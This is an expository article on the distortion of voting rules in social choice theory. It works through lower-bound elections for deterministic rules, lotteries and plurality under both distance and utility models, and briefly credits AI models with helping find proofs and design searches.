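Every pairwise contest is tied 2 to 2, whichever candidate is X. A lottery over m candidates gives at least one of them a probability of 1/m or less, and the designer makes that candidate X. The expected ratio is then at least 3 − 2/m, which is 2.8 for ten candidates and approaches 3 as m grows.

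*Maximal lotteries* attain this bound. In such a lottery, no candidate is preferred to the drawn winner by more than half the voters on average. Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu proved in 2024 that maximal lotteries have distortion at most 3.

### Five candidates that force deterministic rules above 3

The four-voter election above does not rule out a deterministic rule that guarantees distortion 3 from pairwise counts, because the ratio for every candidate is 3. More generally, if rotating the candidates around a cycle leaves the pairwise counts unchanged, no candidate has distortion above 3. An instance that proves a lower bound above 3 must therefore lack this symmetry. It also needs at least five candidates, because Ranked Pairs, which uses only pairwise counts, guarantees 3 for up to four.

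*Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* gives a five-candidate instance that forces a distortion of 3.11287. Rounded to 1,000 voters, the counts are as follows, with each entry showing how many voters prefer the row candidate to the column candidate:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 642 | 393 | 393 | 393 |
| B | 358 | – | 677 | 393 | 393 |
| C | 607 | 323 | – | 716 | 472 |
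| D | 607 | 607 | 284 | – | 756 |
| E | 607 | 607 | 528 | 244 | – |

The majorities form a cycle. E beats A with 607 votes, A beats B with 642, B beats C with 677, C beats D with 716, and D beats E with 756. In this order, each majority after the first is about 5.6% larger than the one before it.

Suppose the rule elects B. The designer makes A the best candidate, gives the others the number 2, and chooses these ballots:

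| Voters | Ballot | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A, B, E, C, D | 0 | 2 |
| 284 | A, D, E, B, C | 0 | 2 |
| 74 | A, E, C, D, B | 0 | 2 |
| 358 | B, C, D, E, A | 1 | 1 |
| 114 | C, D, E, A, B | 1 | 3 |
| 135 | E, C, D, A, B | 1 | 3 |
| Social cost | | 607 | 1,891 |

A's cost is 607, the lowest possible with these counts, because the 607 voters who prefer E to A cannot rank A first and everyone else does in these ballots. B's cost is higher by twice the number of voters who prefer A to B, which is 642. The ratio is therefore 1 + 2 × 642/607 ≈ 3.115. The growing majorities make 642/607 larger than 1.

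The same recipe works if the rule elects C, D or E, with the preceding candidate in the cycle as the best. It fails for A. E beats A by only 607 votes but loses to D by 756, so the ratio would be 1 + 2 × 607/756, or 2.61. For A, the designer uses the numbers from the worked example, with C and D halfway between E and the others, and different ballots:

| Voters | Ballot | Distance to E | Distance to A |
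|---|---|---|---|
| 319 | A, B, C, D, E | 2 | 2 |
| 74 | B, A, C, D, E | 2 | 2 |
| 79 | C, D, E, A, B | 1 | 5 |
| 284 | D, E, B, C, A | 1 | 5 |
| 244 | E, C, D, A, B | 0 | 4 |
| Social cost | | 1,149 | 3,577 |

The ratio is 3.113. These ballots produce the same pairwise counts as the ballots used against B. For example, 642 voters prefer A to B in both elections (319 + 79 + 244 in this one and 35 + 284 + 74 + 114 + 135 in the other). A rule that uses only the pairwise counts must therefore elect the same candidate in both.

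| Elected candidate | Best candidate | Cost of the best | Cost of the winner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | E | 1,149 | 3,577 | 3.113 |
| B | A | 607 | 1,891 | 3.115 |
| C | B | 642 | 1,996 | 3.109 |
| D | C | 677 | 2,109 | 3.115 |
| E | D | 716 | 2,228 | 3.112 |

With 1,000 voters, rounding lowers the guaranteed ratio to 3.109. Larger electorates can approach the published value.

Faster growth along the cycle would give larger ratios, but the ballots limit it. A voter can agree with at most two of the three statements "B above C", "C above D" and "D above B", so the three counts can total at most 2,000. The counts in the table, 677, 716 and 607, total exactly 2,000.

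*Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) proves the current record lower bound of 3.1828, using 17 candidates. The construction consists of 17 elections, one against each possible winner, each with 89 to 125 different ballots. It again gives each candidate the number 0, ½ or 1, and the best candidate is the one preceding that election's winner in a cycle. All 17 elections have the same 136 pairwise counts. Adding a clone of an existing candidate next to the original on every ballot extends the bound to more candidates.

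The same paper gives a deterministic rule with distortion at most 1 + 2√2, about 3.8284, for any number of candidates. For five or six candidates, it lowers the bound to 3.3346. The exact values are unknown even for five candidates.

### Counts for every three candidates

Cai and colleagues proved that the best distortion for lotteries falls from 3 to 7/3 when the rule is given how many voters hold each of the six possible orders of any three candidates. An instance like the four-voter one shows where 7/3 comes from.

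Suppose there are five candidates, and a third of the voters rank X first while two thirds rank X fourth, with the other four candidates in every possible order equally often. In any group of three that includes X, X then comes first, second and last equally often, so all six orders are equally common. The rule therefore has no information that distinguishes the candidates. In the metric that gives every candidate except X the number 2, the average distance from the voters is 2/3 for X and 5/3 for each other candidate, a ratio of 2.5. A lottery can lower this ratio only by drawing X, and some candidate has a probability of at most 1/5. If that candidate is X, the distortion is at least 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.2.

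With more candidates, the designer adjusts the positions. In the limit, a quarter of the voters rank X first and the rest rank X above a third of the other candidates. X's average distance approaches 3/4 and the others' approaches 7/4, so the bound approaches 7/3. For 101 candidates it is 2.327.

Deterministic rules can also achieve lower distortion with larger groups. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* gives a family of rules whose distortion approaches 3 as the groups grow. These rules require only counts of how often each candidate is a voter's favourite or least favourite within a group.

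### Why full rankings do not bring lotteries down to 2

With full rankings and two candidates, the best lottery has distortion 2. Goel and colleagues conjectured that some rule could guarantee distortion 2 for any number of candidates. Charikar and Ramakrishnan disproved the conjecture in 2021, and Pulyassary and Swamy independently did the same. According to Shah, Pulyassary and Swamy's example has seven candidates and gives a lower bound of 2.0631.

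Charikar and Ramakrishnan's smallest instance has three candidates. Two camps of nearly equal size support A and B, and both rank C second. A few voters rank C first. With the shares rounded to 19 voters, the ballots are:

- 9 voters: A, C, B
- 8 voters: B, C, A
- 2 voters: C, B, A

The designer prepares three metrics, one for each possible best candidate, and gives the other two candidates the number 2 each time. The two formulas for these metrics give the social costs:

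| Best candidate | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 28 | 28 | 34 |
| B | 31 | 11 | 27 | 33 |
| C | 37 | 39 | 17 | 24 |
| Weighted total | 2,251 | 2,251 | 2,251 | |

When C is the best candidate, a fair coin toss between A and B has an expected cost of 38, compared with 17 for C, which gives a ratio of 2.24. Giving C more probability lowers this ratio but raises the ratios in the other two metrics. If C always wins, the ratio is 2.8 when A is the best.

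No lottery has a ratio of 2 or less in all three metrics. Multiplying each row by its weight and adding the rows gives every candidate the same total, 2,251, so every lottery has an expected total of 2,251. With the same weights, the costs of the best candidates add up to 34 × 10 + 33 × 11 + 24 × 17 = 1,111. A lottery with a ratio below 2,251/1,111 in all three metrics would have a total below 2,251, so every lottery has a ratio of at least 2.0261 in at least one of them. The lottery that comes closest to balancing the three ratios gives A about 43%, B 40% and C 17%.

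For more candidates, Charikar and Ramakrishnan place the newcomers next to C on the ballots, and no voter ranks them first:

| Candidates | Lower bound for lotteries |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0261 |
| 4 | 2.0496 |
| 7 | 2.0782 |
| 10 | 2.0890 |
| 100 | 2.1104 |
| limit | 2.1126 |

For three candidates the bound is exact, because a lottery that matches it always exists. Charikar and Ramakrishnan conjectured that their bounds are exact for every number of candidates and that no metrics are harder than the simple ones they used. The metric against A in the five-candidate instance contradicts the second part, because the halfway numbers gave a much higher ratio there. Better instances for lotteries may therefore exist, but nobody has found one.

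### Drawing several candidates

The upper bound stayed at 3 until 2024, when Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu reduced it to 2.753. In 2026, Frank and Ye independently reached 2.5 with an equal mixture of two lotteries. One is a maximal lottery, and the other uses a version of Plurality Veto, giving each candidate a probability proportional to their average score during the process.

The next improvements came from *stable k-lotteries*, which generalize maximal lotteries. A lottery over candidates is stable if, for every candidate, the probability that a random voter prefers that candidate to all k independent draws from the lottery is at most 1/(k + 1). For k = 1, this is a maximal lottery. As k grows, the rule approaches picking a random voter's first choice.

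Each value of k has its own bad instance. The lottery gives equal probability to many candidates, all with the number 2, and zero probability to the best candidate X.

- For k = 1, half the voters can rank X first and half can rank X last. X beats a single draw half the time, as the rule allows, and the ratio is 3.
- For k = 100, every voter can rank X above 95.5% of the lottery. X beats 100 draws with probability 0.955^100, or about 1%, which the rule also allows. Every voter is 1 from X and 3 from nearly all the other candidates, and the ratio is 2.91.

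Cai and colleagues show that the best whole numbers for k are 2 and 3, both with distortion 7/3. Shah gets a lower distortion by making k, the number of draws, random. It is 1 with probability 46%, 2 with probability 19%, 9 with probability 16% and 10 with probability 19%. The single draws limit how high X can rank on the average ballot, and the nine or ten draws limit how many voters can rank X first. Shah proves that this rule's distortion is at most 2.1441.

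In a simple instance that comes close to this, every voter ranks X above 57% of the lottery. X beats one draw with probability 0.57, both of two draws with probability 0.325, and all of nine or ten draws almost never. The average over Shah's four values of k is 0.329, just within the limit for stability. The ratio is 1 + 2 × 0.57 = 2.14.

Other probabilities for the number of draws cannot do much better, since Shah proves that none can get distortion below 2.136. He constructs three elections and weights them so that, for every possible number of draws, a weighted sum of three test quantities is negative. The sum is then also negative when the number of draws is random, so at least one of the three elections has distortion above 2.136. The weights 34, 33 and 24 were used in the same way for the three metrics above.

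This result shows that tuning the distribution of the number of draws cannot bring the distortion down to 2.1126. It applies only to rules that fix this distribution before seeing the ballots and always return a lottery that is stable for it. Cai and colleagues have found a lottery outside this family with distortion 2.1248. Instead of counting draws, they give a rival a score of g(r) from each voter who prefers it to a share r of the lottery, where g is an increasing function. Choosing g(r) = r^k gives the stable k-lotteries, but other functions do better. No choice of g brings the distortion below 2.1232.

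### Lotteries over two candidates

A lottery over hundreds of candidates is hard to explain to voters, and most voters may find some of those candidates unacceptable. In 2026, Cai, Gao, Ramakrishnan and Wang therefore studied lotteries that give an equal chance to each place on a short list. They proved that a list of some constant length is enough to bring the distortion below 3, and conjectured that two candidates suffice. Jia and Peng then showed that 164 places are enough, where one candidate may take several places, and that longer lists can bring the distortion as close to 2.5 as desired.

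Seddighin and Seddighin proved that a lottery over two candidates is enough to beat a distortion of 3 if their probabilities may differ. The improvement is a constant, but so small that reducing its reciprocal to 1 takes at least 4,005 successive natural logarithms. It is still open whether a fair coin toss between two well-chosen candidates always beats 3.

No rule that uses a lottery over only two candidates can guarantee distortion below 7/3. Seddighin and Seddighin derive this from a result of Peters. Suppose a share s of the voters prefer some candidate c to both candidates in the lottery. The construction places each of these voters at distance 1 from c and from everyone she ranks above c, and at distance 3 from everyone she ranks below c. It places all other voters at distance 1 from every candidate. Each candidate in the lottery then has a total distance from the voters 1 + 2s times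 that of c, so the lottery's probabilities do not matter.

The designer now needs an election where every pair of candidates faces such a rival with s close to 2/3. One such election has three groups of 100 candidates. The groups appear on the ballots in the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, and the candidates within each group also rotate, through 100 cyclic orders. Each combination of a group order and a rotation is the ballot of one voter, which gives 300 voters.

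- If the lottery uses two candidates from group 2, then 200 voters prefer any member of group 1 to both. The ratio is 700/300, or 2.33.
- If it uses one from group 1 and one from group 2, let c be the candidate just before the first of them in the rotation of group 1. On 198 ballots, c is above both. The ratio is 696/300, or 2.32.

The other pairs are the same up to a rotation of the groups. Larger groups bring the ratio in the second case up to 7/3.

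### How researchers find these instances

The pairwise counts are linear in the share of voters who cast each ballot, and so are the costs once the numbers of a biased metric are fixed. A linear program can therefore search for ballots that make a given winner bad while keeping the counts fixed. For lotteries, Charikar and Ramakrishnan use a linear program whose unknowns are the candidates' probabilities, with one constraint for each metric. The weights in the 19-voter proof are the multipliers of three such constraints.

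With 17 candidates there are about 356 trillion possible ballots, so a program has to select a few useful ones. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* used linear programming to find 1,810 ballots across the 17 elections. Numerical solvers round their results, but the proof needs the pairwise counts to agree exactly. The weights were then recomputed in exact arithmetic, as combinations of 1, τ and τ² with rational coefficients, where τ ≈ 1.0914 is a root of 3τ³ + τ² − τ − 4 = 0. A program checked that the weights are positive, that all the counts agree and that every winner's ratio is at least 1 + 2τ. GPT-based tools were mainly responsible for designing the search and writing the checking code.

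Shah searched over rules rather than instances. His program tried all 6,195 sets of up to four numbers of draws between 1 and 20 and optimized the probabilities for each on a coarse grid. It then refined the best 100 sets on a finer grid and the best 20 of those with stronger methods. The search did not prove a bound, because a grid can miss a bad point between its nodes. Shah therefore rounded the winning probabilities to exact fractions, and a separate program verified the required polynomial inequalities over whole intervals. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, derived all the proofs in the paper, including the lower bound of 2.136. Shah supplied the research directions and search strategies and checked the mathematics.

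Cai and colleagues credit GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra with the main ideas of their analysis. To design their bad elections, they first chose the lottery and the distances, then looked for ballots that make the lottery stable. They have since used the proof checker Lean to narrow the best distortion in their family to between 2.12465 and 2.12466.

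## Plurality when voters have utilities instead of distances

When voters have utilities, as in the model where research on distortion began, plurality's distortion is close to the best that a deterministic rule can achieve. Under distances, its distortion is 2m − 1, far above the 3 that the best deterministic rules guarantee.

Procaccia and Rosenschein proposed the utility model in 2006. Each voter has a hidden non-negative *utility* for each candidate and ranks the candidates from highest utility to lowest, breaking ties either way. The *social welfare* SW(c) of a candidate is the sum of all voters' utilities for c. Higher totals are now better, so distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best candidate's welfare to the winner's. Voters and candidates have no positions, and one voter's utilities don't limit another's.

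### Why utilities need a common scale

Suppose one voter prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. If the rule elects A, let the first voter have utility 1 for A, the second have utility 1,000 for B, and all other utilities be 0. B's total utility is then 1,000 times A's, and replacing 1,000 with larger numbers makes this ratio arbitrarily large. If the rule elects B, swap the 1 and the 1,000. Without further assumptions about utilities, therefore, no deterministic rule has finite distortion.

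Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) give a more realistic example in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*. In a referendum on allowing taller buildings, 10% of the voters are renters who might lose their homes, and each has utility 100 for "yes". The other 90% are homeowners, each with utility 1 for "no". With 100 voters, "no" wins by 90 to 10, although its total utility is 90 and that of "yes" is 1,000.

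The usual remedy is to assume that each voter's utilities sum to 1, as *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) still does. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, describe this as giving all voters equal pools of "utility points". The worst ratio in the two-voter election is then 3. If A wins, this ratio occurs when the first voter has utility 1/2 for each candidate and the second has utility 1 for B, giving totals of 1.5 for B and 0.5 for A. Anshelevich and colleagues point out that the two-candidate example with distances is very similar. It also has one voter who cares about the result and one who does not.

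This strong assumption gives a renter and a homeowner the same total, which removes the problem in the referendum by definition. The rule still has no access to how each voter divides her points among the candidates.

### A common second choice

Take m − 1 voters and candidates a1, a2, … and c. Each voter has a different first choice among the a's, and all of them rank c second. Plurality has a tie among the a's, and the tie-breaking rule picks a1. The designer lets a1's voter spread her utility evenly, while everyone else splits hers between her first choice and c. With four candidates:

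| Voter | Ballot | Utility for a1 | a2 | a3 | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1, c, a2, a3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | a2, c, a3, a1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | a3, c, a2, a1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Social welfare | | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 5/4 |

The ratio is 5. For general m, the winner's welfare is 1/m and c's is 1/m + (m − 2)/2, so the ratio is

1 + m(m − 2)/2

This is 2.5 for three candidates, 5 for four and 41 for ten.

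The usual ways of removing ties also work here. With 100 copies of each voter and one more like voter 1, a1 wins outright and the ratio is 4.96. To remove the equal utilities, the designer can multiply each utility in the table by 0.99 and then add 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001 in ballot order. Every preference is then strict, each voter's utilities still sum to 1, and the ratio in the three-voter election is about 4.9. No four-point test is necessary, because any utilities that are consistent with the ballots and sum to 1 are allowed.

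### The bound for every deterministic rule

If another rule elects a different voter's first choice on these ballots, the designer makes that voter the one who spreads her utility evenly. If it elects c, the designer gives every voter utility 1 for her first choice and 0 for everyone else. Then c has welfare 0 and each of the a's has welfare 1, so the ratio is infinite.

Every deterministic rule therefore has distortion at least 1 + m(m − 2)/2. For three candidates, a simpler election from Boutilier and colleagues gives a better bound. Half the voters rank a first and half rank b first. If a wins, suppose a's supporters spread their utility evenly over all candidates and b's supporters put all of theirs on b. The ratio is then m + 1, which is 4 for three candidates and 5 for four, where the two bounds are equal. From five candidates on, the election with the common second choice gives the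 higher bound.

Plurality's distortion is at most m², which matches the order of the lower bound. Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010) prove this in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*. At least n/m voters rank the winner first, and each has utility at least 1/m for the winner, because a voter's favourite cannot have less than the average utility. The winner's welfare is therefore at least n/m². No candidate's welfare exceeds n, so the ratio is at most m².

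A closer count gives the exact value. Let W be the winner, with w first places, and X the best candidate, with x.

- The w voters who rank W first give X no more than they give W.
- The x voters who rank X first give X at most 1 more than W.
- The others rank X second or lower, so they give X at most 1/2.

X's lead in welfare is at most x + (n − w − x)/2, which is at most n/2 because x ≤ w. Dividing by n/m² and adding 1 gives an upper bound of 1 + m²/2. The instance attains this bound if we add one voter who ranks c first with utility 1. With four candidates, c then has welfare 9/4 and a1 has welfare 1/4, a ratio of 9.

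*Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) states the looser upper bound 1 + m(m − 1), but its proofs contain all the steps above. It also proves that order m² is the best possible for deterministic rules. The sharper constants show that plurality is nearly optimal, not just of the right order. For 100 candidates, its distortion is 5,001, and no deterministic rule can have less than 4,901.

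### The same ballots with distances

The ballots in the table also fit the distance model. Put c, a2, a3 and voters 2 and 3 at one point, a1 at distance 2, and voter 1 at distance 1 from all four candidates. The total distance is 5 to a1 and 1 to c, so the ratio is again 5. With more candidates the two models part ways:

| Candidates | Ratio for a1 with utilities | Ratio for a1 with distances |
|---|---|---|
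| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 41 | 17 |
| 100 | 4,901 | 197 |

In both models a1 can win with only one of m − 1 first places, which produces one factor of m. With utilities, the voter who ranks a1 first produces a second factor, because she spreads one point over m candidates and the utility she gets from a1 shrinks as m grows. In the distance model this voter is halfway between a1 and c, so she adds half the distance between them to c's cost, however many candidates there are.

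The two settings differ more if the rule elects c. Everyone except a1's voter prefers c to a1. With distances, this means that each of them is at least half as far from a1 as c is, so a1's total distance to the voters cannot be small. The ceiling from the first section then limits c's ratio to 1 + 2/(m − 2), or 1.25 for ten candidates. With utilities, ranking second does not guarantee c any value, because a voter may rank c above eight others and value all nine at 0.

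The fixed total of 1 thus takes the place of the triangle inequality, but it limits each voter separately. A first choice is worth at least 1/m, a candidate in place j is worth at most 1/j, and any candidate below first place may be worth 0. Caragiannis and colleagues turn these limits into a formula for the worst ratio between a winner W and a rival X on any given ballots:

1 + m·G/w

Again, w is the number of voters who rank W first. G is the sum of 1 divided by X's place on the ballot, taken over all voters who prefer X to W. In the four-candidate election, c beats a1 on two ballots and is second on both, so G = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and the ratio is 1 + 4 × 1/1 = 5.

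The formula also shows why the designer needs a common second choice with utilities, while splitting votes among equally good candidates is enough with distances. In plurality's instance on a line, m − 1 voters are at distance 0 from all m − 1 good candidates. With utilities, a voter who likes m − 1 candidates equally can give each only 1/(m − 1). Each good candidate then gets a total of 1 from these voters and 1/m from the poor candidate's supporter, so the ratio is only m + 1. To reach order m², the voters must all give their second-highest utility to the same candidate.

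### Good in one model, bad in the other

Only first places guarantee a candidate any welfare, so a rule that elects a candidate whom no voter ranks first has unbounded distortion. With four or more candidates, c beats every rival head-to-head in the instance, so Copeland and Ranked Pairs elect it. Borda also elects c in the four-candidate election, by 6 points to at most 5. For deterministic rules, using the rankings below first place cannot improve the order of the guarantee, whereas under distances it lowers the guarantee from 2m − 1 to 3.

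Plurality Veto, which attains that 3, also does badly with utilities. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, prove it with ballots like these:

| Voters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | a1 | c | a2 |
| 99 | a2 | c | a3 |
| 99 | a3 | c | a1 |
| 3 | c | any | a1, a2 and a3 once each |

Plurality Veto never elects a candidate with more last places than first places. Each of the a's has 100 last places and 99 first places, so c wins. If c's three supporters spread their utility evenly over the candidates and every other voter gives all of theirs to their first choice, c has welfare 0.75 and a1 has 99.75. The ratio of a1's welfare to c's is 133, and it grows with the number of voters.

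Gkatzelis and colleagues remedy this by removing candidates with very few first-place votes before running Plurality Veto. In one version the threshold is n/(7m), or about 11 first-place votes in this election, so c is removed. This rule has distortion at most 10 with distances and at most 7m² with utilities. They also prove that no deterministic rule can achieve both distortion of order m² with utilities and the optimal 3 with distances.

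### How much the result depends on the assumptions

If each voter's highest utility is 1, rather than the sum of her utilities, a1's supporter can no longer weaken her support by spreading her utility across the candidates. The plurality winner's welfare is then at least n/m, and the distortion falls to m. Flanigan and colleagues use the same ballots with a common second choice to prove that no deterministic rule can have distortion below m − 1. Their results also cover utilities that run from 0 to 1, which *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) mentions as an alternative. Plurality remains nearly optimal under these scales, but its distortion loses the second factor of m, which comes entirely from fixing the sum.

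Measuring distortion as a ratio also affects how candidates compare. With ten candidates and nine voters, electing c can lose at most 1 unit of welfare, because only one voter prefers any given rival to c. Electing a1 can lose 4. Yet c has infinite distortion, because its welfare in the worst case is 0. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore also study *regret*, the largest possible loss per voter. In their experiments, the rule that minimizes regret did better on average than the rule that minimizes worst-case distortion, even when they measured the results by distortion.

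The ranking of the rules reverses if voters make random errors. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, let utilities lie between 0 and 1 and use the Plackett–Luce model, here with a parameter β that grows as voters become more accurate. In large elections, Copeland and Borda have distortion at most

β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5 this is 5.07 for any number of candidates. Plurality's distortion is at least about half the smaller of m and e^β, or about 50 for β = 5 and 100 candidates. The infinite ratio for c required every voter to rank c second while valuing it no more than the candidates below it. Random errors would disrupt that order, as in the Borda instance.

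### Lotteries

Randomization helps far more here than it does with distances. The best distortion a randomized rule can guarantee is of order √m. Boutilier and colleagues proved the lower bound, and Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues found the first rule that attains it (*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*).

A lottery can achieve a low ratio on the ballots with a common second choice. If it elects c with probability 1/2 and otherwise draws one of the a's at random, it does well whether the voters value c or only their favourites. Its ratio is at most 2(m − 1)/(m − 2), or 2.25 for ten candidates. Proving the lower bound of order √m therefore requires different ballots.

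A simple randomized rule from Boutilier and colleagues has close to the lowest possible distortion. Half the time it picks a candidate uniformly at random, and half the time it picks one with probability proportional to their points under the harmonic rule. For 100 candidates, its distortion is at most 48, compared with at least 4,901 for every deterministic rule.
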